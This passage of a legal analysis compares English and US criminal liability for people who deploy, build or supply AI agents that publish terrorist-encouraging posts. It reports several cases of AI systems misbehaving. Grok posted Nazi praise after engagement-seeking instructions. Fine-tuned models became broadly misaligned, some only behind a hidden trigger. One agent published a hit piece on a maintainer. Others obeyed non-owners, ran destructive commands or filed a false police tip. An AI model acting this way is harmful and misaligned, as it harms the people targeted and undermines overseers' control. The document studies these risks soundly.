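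A careful prosecutor would still look for something the deployer did after the warning, such as paying for another month of the agent software or giving the agent a new tool. Relying on a new act would avoid the argument over whether failing to stop the agent is enough.

### Choosing not to look

A deployer might respond to the warning by turning off notifications and telling the agent to stop sending reports. English law can treat such a person as knowing a fact that they strongly suspected and deliberately avoided confirming, which is called wilful blindness. An example is a landlord who suspects that tenants are growing cannabis and stays away from the house to avoid seeing the plants.

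The doctrine adds little to the offences in the 2006 Act, because someone who avoids looking for this reason must already be aware of a risk. It matters more for section 12(1A), which requires knowledge of what an opinion supports. Suppose the first message praised a banned group, the deployer read it on day seven and stopped looking at the page, and the second message praised the group again. The prosecution could argue that the deployer in effect knew what the agent was posting.

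The defence could reasonably answer that wilful blindness concerns facts that already exist, and that there was no second message to know about until the agent wrote it. That answer weakens the longer the message stays on the page while the deployer refuses to look.

Forgetting or being too busy to check the page is not wilful blindness, and neither is ordinary ignorance. One of the defendants in *R v ABJ* said in her defence statement that when she gave her speech, the day after the attack on Israel, she had very little information and did not know that the attack was mainly attributed to Hamas. If that is true, her case is quite different from that of someone who avoids the news in order to claim ignorance.

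### Leaving the agent running

If a court did not accept that the deployer was still publishing on day nine, the prosecution would have to argue that failing to stop the agent was itself criminal. English law does not usually punish people for failing to act, so a stranger who watches someone drown commits no offence.

*R v Miller* (1982) provides an exception for people who create a danger. James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but once he realised what he had done, he had a duty to take reasonable steps to deal with it, even if that only meant calling the fire brigade.

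Like the defendant in *Miller*, the deployer of an AI agent may start something without criminal fault, discover that it is doing harm and leave it alone. But Hall thinks it "highly doubtful" that the creator of a generative AI system has a duty like the one in *Miller*. No court has applied *Miller* to a danger that arises from helping people to produce speech. The media have no general duty to censor themselves in anticipation of how the public might react. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, but the BBC had no legal duty to consider that a viewer might respond in this way. Hall also thinks it should be rare for someone to be a terrorist through an omission. One existing exception is the offence of failing to tell the police about an imminent attack.

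These are good reasons not to impose a duty on the model's developer, which has millions of customers and does not control what they publish. They are less persuasive for the deployer. The BBC's documentary was lawful, and Osborne alone decided to kill. But the message on the war page is terrorist content, and the offence is complete when it appears, whether or not any reader acts on it. The deployer knows which account is publishing it and can easily stop it.

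The harder problem is that *Miller* concerned damage to property. A person can damage property by letting a fire burn, but it is less natural to say that someone publishes a statement by failing to prevent it. A court reluctant to extend *Miller* to speech might instead find that the deployer was still using the account, which leads to the same result without creating a new duty. If the company that supplies the agent software keeps the service running for a customer after a warning, it is still acting, so a prosecutor would not need *Miller* to show that it had helped.

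### Police notices

The police could also respond to the first message with a notice under section 3 of the 2006 Act, requiring the deployer to remove or change it. The threshold for serving a notice is lower than for the offence, because Parliament did not extend the reasonable person test to notices when it changed the offences in 2019. It is enough that any one person who might see the post would be likely to understand it as encouraging terrorism, so a notice does not prove that the post was criminal.

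Section 3 requires the police to deliver a notice by hand or by recorded post, so the reader's warning on day seven has no effect under it. If a constable had handed the deployer a notice that day, the law could have treated the deployer as endorsing the first message from day ten at the earliest, or later if a weekend or bank holiday fell in between. The prosecution would still have to prove recklessness, although the notice would be very strong evidence that the deployer knew of the danger.

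The rule on repeat statements covers a deployer who deleted the first message and left the agent running, but not one who ignored the notice, because it is written for cases where the original statement was taken down. Parliament cannot have meant to favour the deployer who ignored the police. The gap may not matter much in practice, since that deployer would still have to show that readers clearly understood that the second message was not the deployer's view.

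The police have never used the power, so no court has tested any of this. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation explains that Parliament drafted the provision for the unlikely event of internet service providers being prosecuted. According to the Open Rights Group's page on the *Terrorism Act 2006*, as of 2013 the police unit responsible for online terrorist material had never served a formal notice on a service provider, because providers removed material willingly when asked.

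Informal removal gets posts offline quickly but may do little to establish the deployer's state of mind. If the platform deletes a post at the request of the police without telling the deployer, the deployer might not learn why it was removed, or even that it has gone, while the agent continues to post. An email from the platform saying that it removed the post for encouraging terrorism would have none of the legal consequences of a notice, but it would be almost equally good evidence of what the deployer knew.

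## How foreseeable it is that an agent will produce extremist material

The likelihood that an agent will incite violence is relevant to both parts of the recklessness test, which are whether the deployer saw the risk and whether it was reasonable to take it. An expert witness could point to tests of chatbots, a scandal over a chatbot that posts on social media, experiments on further training, and a few cases of agents doing things nobody had asked for. Hardly any of this evidence concerns an agent with a harmless instruction and its own account.

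### Two kinds of foresight

Krook is largely right that neither the developer nor the user can predict an agent's specific acts. A developer with millions of users can still be virtually certain that some outputs will be illegal, but it is much harder to foresee that a given agent will publish something illegal when given a particular task.

Suppose an agent like the one on the war page writes 20 posts a day and one post in 10,000 incites terrorism (both figures are invented). Over nine days the agent writes 180 posts, and the chance that at least one of them is incitement is about 1.8%. If 100,000 people run such agents, they will together publish about 1,800 criminal posts in that time. The developer of the model they all use can be certain that some agents will publish incitement, even though each deployer can reasonably expect that their own agent won't.

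Many AI agents are already in use. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. The available studies give only indirect evidence of how often agents produce incitement.

### Chatbots that play extremists

LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024) reported that Hall, posing as a member of the public, talked to several chatbots on Character.ai, a site where users create characters for other people to chat with. One was "Abu Mohammad al-Adna", whose creator described him as a senior Islamic State commander. The bot tried to recruit Hall and glorified the group freely, according to Allen's *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025). Hall then briefly made an Osama bin Laden bot, which expressed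 extremist beliefs just as openly.

Kye Allen, who researches far-right extremism, did something similar for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network. A bot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a good place to start. Another, built around a far-right meme, disavowed violence but applauded the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. A third, whose username played on the Christchurch attacker's name, produced only nonsense, including a claim to be a thermal camera from the future. None of the replies Allen describes calls for an attack.

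These were informal trials with no sample size, and both men picked bots that looked promising. They show that a model told to play an extremist will often do so, which weakens any claim by someone who writes such a character and connects it to a public account that its extremist output was unforeseeable. They are much weaker evidence of what a model will do when told to enlarge an audience.

Hall concluded that what a chatbot produces depends overwhelmingly on what people ask it, even if someone has trained it to sympathise with terrorists. For example, the bin Laden bot will give a recipe for lemon sponge if asked for one. In a second article, *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025), Allen argues that chatbots tend to reflect users' own preoccupations back to them, because their replies depend on what the user has written, whereas a film is the same for everyone who watches it. Allen thinks that violence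 resulting from this will be rare, though "not entirely random".

This could help a deployer who asked for nothing sinister. But the agent on the war page responds to war news and angry followers, and that material is much closer in subject to murder than to baking.

### The test of ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran the largest test bearing on what developers could have known. They posed as 13-year-old boys interested in committing violence, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. They ran 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 and analysed 720 responses, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

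On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not.

Character.AI went beyond helping and encouraged violence in seven cases, including a suggestion to "use a gun" on the head of a health insurance company. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes this as unprompted, meaning that the testers had not asked for encouragement, although they had already signalled an interest in violence. If the researchers divided the 720 responses evenly among the chatbots, the seven cases would be about one in ten of Character.AI's responses.

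A prosecutor should be careful with these figures because the test measured help with attacks, such as advice on weapons and maps of buildings. The testers did not ask any chatbot to write propaganda, and no chatbot published anything. A model that provides a map of a school might still refuse to write a call to murder. The test also used products from late 2025, and developers have since replaced many of those models.

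The differences in refusal rates between products are more useful in court than the average. Kaun (2026), presenting the results for the Center, argues that Claude's refusals prove that effective safeguards are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a campaigner's inference. A developer trying to show that it acted reasonably would have to explain why its product refused so much less often than a rival's.

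A newer test comes closer to measuring persuasion. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack, has built a benchmark called Elevate and used it to test 11 chatbots for the risk that they radicalise a user with a grievance. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes this as a risk that almost nobody else is measuring. If that was still true in November 2026, a developer could say that there were few standard tests to run, though it could also have written its own.

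### Grok and the pursuit of engagement

Grok is the closest real case to the war page. Elon Musk's company xAI runs this chatbot on the social network X, where it replies to users publicly from its own account without anyone approving the replies first. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and apologised, and criminal inquiries followed abroad.

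In an explanation published four days later, the company blamed a change to the software around the model and said the underlying model was not at fault. The change, which was live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, keep its replies engaging and not worry about offending the politically correct. The company said this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

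This is the company's own account of its failure, and outsiders cannot check all of it. If it is right, a few lines of ordinary-sounding instructions were enough to make a mainstream chatbot praise Nazis in public within a day. The deployer of the war page gave an instruction with a similar aim. The defence would answer that the deployer never told the agent to be offensive, that many of the users talking to Grok were trying to provoke it, and that praise of Hitler is extremist material but not necessarily terrorist content.

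xAI itself had less excuse for being surprised. In May 2025 Grok had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions, and the company had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. By July it knew that a small change in the wording could put extremist claims on a public account.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the preferences of simulated readers, who were themselves language models playing people of different backgrounds. On the social media task, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, although the models were instructed to stick to the facts. This is probably the best evidence that an agent rewarded for attention will gradually behave worse. However, the deployer did not train a model. The agent on the war page only reads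 its own audience figures, and even a large rise in falsehoods falls short of incitement to murder.

### What further training can do to a model

Someone who fine-tunes a model on extremist material can expect extremist output. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism, and let it post there through automated accounts. It published about 15,000 posts in a day, many of them as offensive as the board's usual content. Kilcher could not have predicted the exact posts, but he could hardly have doubted that many would be offensive.

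Harmless-looking training can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The training data contained no politics. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis.

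This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it. This suggests that the model had picked up something like bad faith from the examples. The researchers also produced a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so anyone testing it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

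Later work suggests that the finding is not limited to one model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The effect appeared even in very small models. The version of the Betley team's paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of around 50% for a stronger OpenAI model.

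Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern inside misaligned models that corresponds to a "toxic persona", and reversed the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A company may therefore be able to detect and correct the problem if it has access to the model's internals and a reason to look. Inspecting the training data is less reliable. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026).

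Suppose a marketing firm fine-tunes a model on years of misleading advertisements and sells it for running social media pages, and the model then calls for attacks. The firm did not intend this and may never have imagined it. But since 2025, anyone who modifies models professionally has had good reason to know that training on one kind of dishonesty can have wider effects, known as emergent misalignment. Under English law, the firm's responsibility would still depend on what the people there were actually aware of. Internal messages about the research, or test results they had ignored, would be strong evidence against them. A hobbyist who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have been careless at most.

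The defence can also use this research to argue that a deployer who downloaded a model in good faith had no way of seeing the danger from the outside, because a model can behave badly as a result of training a stranger did months earlier, or only when a hidden trigger appears.

### Agents that act without being told

Several incidents in 2026 make it harder to believe a deployer who claims it never occurred to them that software would publish something on its own initiative. None of those incidents involved extremist material.

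In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, rejected code because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied asking for the article. But the operator had given the agent standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down, and by Shambaugh's account left it running for six days after the article appeared.

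Nobody can fully verify the operator's story, and a guilty operator would tell the same one. If it is true, it closely resembles the war page. A person sets up an agent with a general goal, the agent publicly attacks somebody, and the person knows and does nothing for days. The instructions about strong opinions would interest a prosecutor, because they made a public quarrel more likely even though they did not mention one.

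The findings of Shapira and colleagues give the defence some support. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The eleven case studies include agents obeying people who were not their owners, disclosing sensitive information, running destructive commands and spreading libellous claims to other agents. But people started most of the agents' actions. The software prompted each agent every half hour to check whether anything needed doing, but the agents very rarely used these checks to pursue a goal. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

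Bugs in the scheduling software may explain part of this, and the study dates from early 2026, when agents were weaker than they are now. Because it was designed to find failures, it doesn't estimate how often they occur. It is better evidence that outsiders can push an agent into harmful communication than that an agent will produce it on its own. That may be enough to make such communication foreseeable when an agent runs a page with thousands of angry followers.

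Developers can miss what their own agents send out. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually after it encountered a restriction. In July one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

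A prosecutor could argue that if a leading developer failed to foresee extremist output in its own tests, deployers should know not to leave an agent unsupervised. The defence could argue from the same failure that an ordinary person running a web page could not have foreseen it either.

### What each person could have foreseen

The developer of a general model can be sure that some of its output will be illegal, but these studies give it no way to identify the war page in advance. Monitoring can give it more specific knowledge. OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. According to Security Management, the company had judged that the account did not show "credible and imminent planning", and the user opened a second one. That case involved an attack rather than a publication, but a developer that flags an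 account for producing propaganda would have the same kind of knowledge.

The company that builds the agent software can foresee that some customers' agents will send messages that nobody wanted, since the incidents of 2026 put the whole industry on notice. But those incidents do not show that such messages will encourage terrorism. A company that also writes the agent's instructions and runs its public account, as xAI does, is in a worse position, because after one extremist episode it has good reason to expect another unless it has changed something.

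People who train a model on propaganda, or give it the character of a terrorist commander, can foresee the kind of material it will publish once somebody connects it to an account. For people who modify a model for unrelated reasons, the evidence supports finding only a general awareness that training can go wrong, and only if they knew about the research or had tested the result.

When the agent is first deployed, the published evidence does not show that it is likely to incite violence. Most of the worst output came from bots playing extremists or responding to users who asked for something violent. El and Zou's work and the Grok affair are evidence to the contrary, but a prosecutor would need to show that the deployer knew of them or something similar. A news article about Grok that the deployer had saved would be stronger proof of that knowledge than an expert's review of the literature.

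By day seven the deployer has much better evidence. Suppose that 99 in 100 agents set up like this one publish incitement once in 10,000 posts, and that the other has drifted to once in 100. At 20 posts a day, the chance of incitement in any three days is about 1%. If the agent publishes such a message in its first six days, the probability that it has drifted rises from 1% to about 37%, and the chance of another message in the next three days rises to about 17%. These rates are also invented, and the calculation treats posts as independent. On the war page the posts had been getting angrier for days because angrier posts did better, so the real risk of a second message was probably higher.

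## The United States: protected speech, material support and aiding a crime

Suppose that if the agent on the war page is left running after day seven, there is a one-in-six chance that it will call for attacks again by day nine. In England that would be strong evidence of recklessness, but in the United States it would probably not support a charge. Congress has never created a general offence of encouraging terrorism, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech would not allow one based on recklessness.

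### Why there is no offence of encouraging terrorism

The First Amendment lets the government punish only a few kinds of speech for their content, including incitement, threats and defamation. The test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally, where he said that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government went on suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish people for advocating violence only if their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

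Section 1 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* would fail this test. It covers praise for past attacks, applies even if violence is neither likely nor imminent, and requires only recklessness.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan explained why the US Supreme Court requires intent for incitement. Inciting words can do harm even when a "clueless speaker" does not grasp their effect, but they are often very close to political protest, and in the early twentieth century the Court had failed to protect people who merely advocated lawbreaking. Kagan described the required state of mind as specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". Knowledge here means being aware that a result is practically certain.

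A deployer who only suspected that the agent might call for attacks, or who never thought of it, is therefore safe from a charge of incitement. The warning on day seven changes little, because a one-in-six chance is far from practical certainty. Even a deployer who was certain that the agent would post such a message would be guilty of incitement only if they also knew or intended that readers would act on it.

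The deployer who wanted the posts has the necessary intention but could still escape conviction. The message on day six tells followers to attack civilians where they live, without naming a time or a target. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the police arrested a protester who had said the crowd would take the street later. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because his words at most advocated illegal action at some indefinite time. The message on the war page is far more violent but just as vague about timing.

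An agent could meet the imminence requirement more easily than a pamphlet. If an agent replied to people in a riot and told them which building to burn next, the danger would be immediate. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the deployer intended it.

Federal law also punishes soliciting a violent felony, if the defendant intends another person to commit it and the circumstances strongly confirm that intention. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two alleged leaders of the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network on the messaging service Telegram, with soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, among other offences. Solicitation fits better than incitement where the deployer wanted the posts, because the crime need not be imminent. However, an appeal to the public that names no victim is a weak example of solicitation.

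If Congress passed a law against encouraging terrorism, the courts would probably narrow it. A federal immigration statute punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a foreigner to live in the country illegally. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld it by reading those words to cover only the purposeful solicitation or facilitation of specific acts known to be unlawful. A terrorism law read the same way would exclude most of what section 1 covers.

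### Material support for terrorist organisations

American prosecutors rely heavily on two statutes about helping terrorists. The first, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* (section 2339B of the U.S. Code), applies to anyone who knowingly provides support to a foreign group on the government's list. The defendant must know that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

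"Material support" means any property or service, apart from medicine and religious materials. In the US Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), two American citizens and six organisations wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka with their peaceful activities, for example by teaching PKK members to use international law to settle disputes. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could forbid even this, because such help frees up a group's other resources and lends it legitimacy.

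The same judgment protects people who support a group on their own initiative. Section 2339B excludes those who act "entirely independently" of the organisation, and the Court held that advocacy is a service to a group only if the speaker coordinates it with the group or acts at its direction. Supporters may praise the PKK in writing and even join it, whereas in London carrying its flag at a demonstration can be a crime.

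The Court did not decide how much coordination is too much, because the plaintiffs had described their plans only in general terms. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that the distinction between coordinated and independent speech made sense. He reasoned that if speech is dangerous because it makes a terrorist group look legitimate, independent praise can have the same effect.

Tarek Mehanna's case tested how the distinction applies to propaganda. Mehanna, who lived near Boston, went to Yemen in 2004 to look for a terrorist training camp but did not find one. From 2005 he translated Arabic material, some of it produced by al-Qaeda, and posted it on a website for sympathisers. Prosecutors argued that both the trip and the translations were material support, and a jury convicted him. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions and a sentence of 17 and a half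 years in *United States v. Mehanna* (2013).

The judges approved the instruction that independent advocacy is not a crime even if it advances the group's goals. They also held that a defendant need not have a direct link to the group. But the Yemen trip was enough to support the convictions, so they did not decide whether the evidence about the translations would also have been enough. A commentary on the law and security website Just Security concluded that the case would therefore not be the important First Amendment precedent many had expected.

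#### An agent that works with a banned group

If the agent on the war page praises a listed group without any contact with it, nobody has provided the group with a service, even if the deployer wanted the praise. This changes if the group's media office sends the deployer themes for the week and the deployer passes them to the agent.

The agent could also start the coordination itself. Suppose it notices that the group's supporters share its posts widely, writes to an account the group runs, and begins publishing what the group requests. A deployer who is unaware of this has not knowingly provided anything. But if the reader's warning on day seven includes copies of those exchanges and the deployer leaves the agent running, the deployer knows that the page is publishing material at the group's request. The prosecution would not need to prove a wish to promote terrorism, because under *Humanitarian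 Law Project* knowledge of the group's connection to terrorism is enough. The defence would argue that failing to switch something off is not providing it. A prosecutor would answer that the deployer was still supplying the account and paying for the software.

Section 2339B may pose a greater risk to those who supply an AI agent than to the person who deploys it. Software is intangible property, and running it for somebody is a service, so a company that knowingly gives a listed group an AI agent commits the offence even if the group uses it only to write letters to the United Nations. The offence is supplying the group, so liability does not depend on what the agent later publishes. A company that does not know who its customer is commits no offence, and neither does a sympathiser who trains a model on the group's propaganda and releases it without the group's involvement. In England, the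 sympathiser could face a long sentence for helping others to encourage terrorism.

The second statute, section 2339A, does not require a listed group. It covers support that the defendant knows or intends will be used for one of a long list of crimes, such as bombings or killing Americans abroad. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* (2016), a defendant cannot break this law unknowingly, although the word "knowingly" does not appear before "provides". The First Circuit added that the defendant must also know the purpose of the support. The statute would fit a programmer who builds an agent to find targets for a man planning an attack. It fits the war page poorly, because the deployer knows of no planned crime that the posts would serve.

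### Bomb-making instructions and threats

An agent's posting of bomb-making instructions may fall under a different federal offence, 18 U.S.C. section 842(p), which carries up to 20 years in prison. It forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make them, if the defendant intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it for one.

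Under 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), distributing information about making explosives is an offence if the distributor intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A deployer whose agent reposts a manual because it is popular has neither that intent nor that knowledge. In the UK, by contrast, a person who knowingly keeps such a manual can be guilty under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* without planning to use it or pass it on. The American offence could apply to a human adviser who answers a customer's questions about detonators after the customer has announced an attack. If a chatbot answers instead, the company has distributed the information, but perhaps nobody there knows what the customer intends.

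Under the Constitution, recklessness is enough to convict someone of making threats, though not of incitement. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which imagined harm coming to her. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would have felt threatened. The Supreme Court set aside the conviction because the state also had to prove that he was aware of a substantial risk that his messages would seem threatening and sent them anyway, though not that he meant to threaten her.

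A threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The message on day six urges other people to attack, so it is probably not a threat. But an agent trying to provoke reactions could easily write to a local politician, in the page's name, that "we" are coming to the politician's house. Whether those words are a threat depends on what they convey to the reader, so it makes no difference that software chose them.

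The deployer would still have a defence. In a footnote, the Court said that the state must prove the defendant knew what the message contained, although recklessness is enough as to whether others would find it threatening. For example, a person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that there is a threatening letter inside cannot be liable for the letter. The UK Supreme Court drew almost the same distinction in *R v ABJ*.

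The comparison with a courier is imperfect because a courier does not commission the letter or benefit from the attention it attracts, whereas the deployer asked the agent to write and wanted the attention. A prosecutor could argue that the deployer is more like someone who employs a ghostwriter with a violent temper and tells the writer to post the letters without showing them to anybody. The Court's footnote about envelopes described a point on which both sides agreed, and it does not settle whether a sender is liable after deliberately arranging not to see the contents.

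Federal law on threats may require a more culpable mental state than the Constitution does. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough to convict under the main federal threats statute, and left open whether recklessness is.

### Helping with a federal crime

A person who aids and abets a federal crime is punishable as a principal under 18 U.S.C. section 2(a), but, as in England, somebody has to commit the crime. The United States has no offence of encouraging terrorism, so American developers cannot be liable for aiding that offence, whatever they knew. Their main risk comes from crimes such as murder, threats and material support.

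In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a drug deal ended in gunfire, and prosecutors could not be sure who had fired. They argued that Justus Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug crime even if one of the others was the shooter. The Supreme Court held that an aider must take an active step towards the crime and intend to facilitate all of it, so Rosemond had to know about the gun early enough to walk away. Under this test, a company that helps customers run social media accounts does not intend the threats that one of the accounts sends.

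In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack. A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued the companies under a law that makes those who aid certain acts of terrorism pay damages. They said the companies knew that the group recruited on their sites and did too little to stop it. The Court held that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and the Court regarded their recommendation software as working the same way whatever the content.

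*Taamneh* was a civil case, and the Court described civil and criminal aiding as only roughly similar. A developer could still rely on it, because the prosecution has to prove more in a criminal case. But Facebook passed on what the terrorists had written, whereas a language model writes the message, which weakens the comparison. The Court also left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. It cited a 1943 case about a firm that mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could need.

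#### Rulings since Taamneh

The Court has since rejected several other attempts to hold companies liable for what customers did. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers aided illegal sales by supplying dealers who armed drug cartels. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had alleged indifference rather than assistance.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar copyright verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and keeps the service running. The music companies needed to show that Cox had induced the piracy or tailored its service to it. In a criminal case, a model trained on a terrorist group's propaganda would look like a tailored service,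 but a general model would not.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on claims by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government persecute them. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action Under Alien Tort Statute* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the torture law one plaintiff relied on does not cover aiding and abetting. The law firm White & Case takes this to mean that only Congress can create such liability. Congress has already created it for federal crimes in section 2(a), so the ruling does not help a defendant prosecuted for aiding one.

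#### What prosecutors look for

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on generative AI and criminal liability, compares two prosecutions to show the difference between helping criminals and merely serving them. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote customers' adverts to hide what they were selling and coached them on how to get past the site's moderators. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx kept delivering parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial in 2016.

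The guide concludes that prosecutors should ask how detailed the help was, whether that help mainly benefited criminals and whether the company built its business around them. The company that supplies the agent software on the war page resembles FedEx, even after the reader's warning. It would be more like Backpage if its support staff showed the deployer how to keep violent posts from being taken down.

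In a speech in August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". The speech was about cryptocurrency, but Galeotti described the law as neutral between technologies. His statement is policy, which a later administration could change.

State law can differ. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court considered a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) recounts that he was not guilty because he did not intend to promote prostitution and charged those customers the usual price. New York, however, has an offence of criminal facilitation, which applies to someone who believes they are probably helping a person to commit a crime. This is closer to the English belief offence, but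 in New York the crime must actually take place.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act says that no provider or user of an online service shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why Facebook is not normally liable for its users' lies. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not stop a federal prosecution for any of the offences above. It does override conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's executives on this ground, and federal prosecutors charged them in 2018.

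Section 230's criminal exception does not cover federal civil claims either. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, the US Supreme Court noted that an appeals court had held that section 230 barred most of the claims. The Supreme Court declined to decide how far section 230's protection extends because the claims failed anyway after *Taamneh*, according to Mayer Brown (2023).

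Whether section 230 covers text generated by a model depends on who provided the information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. The social media site that carries the war page has a strong claim to protection because the post came from someone else's account, but the model's developer has a much weaker claim. At the hearing in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that software that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected.

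Section 230 also protects users, and in 2006 California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. A deployer could therefore argue that the developer's model wrote the message and that the deployer merely passed it on. The developer could argue that the message came from the deployer, who set the goal and owned the account. Because partial responsibility for a message is enough to count as providing it, a court could find that both provided it and that neither is immune.

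Peter Henderson's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Stanford HAI, 2023) summarises a paper he wrote with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley. A developer could preserve an argument for immunity by designing a model to combine extracts from other people's pages, as a search engine does. The more a developer trains a model to express the developer's own preferences, including those about safety, the weaker that argument becomes. The law may therefore give companies a reason to do less to control their models.

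### Whose speech an agent's post is

Software has no constitutional rights, so the First Amendment protects an agent's post only if it protects some person's interest in it. Henderson, Lemley and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh have argued that it usually does, because developers may be speaking through their models and the public has a right to receive information whoever wrote it. For that right they rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

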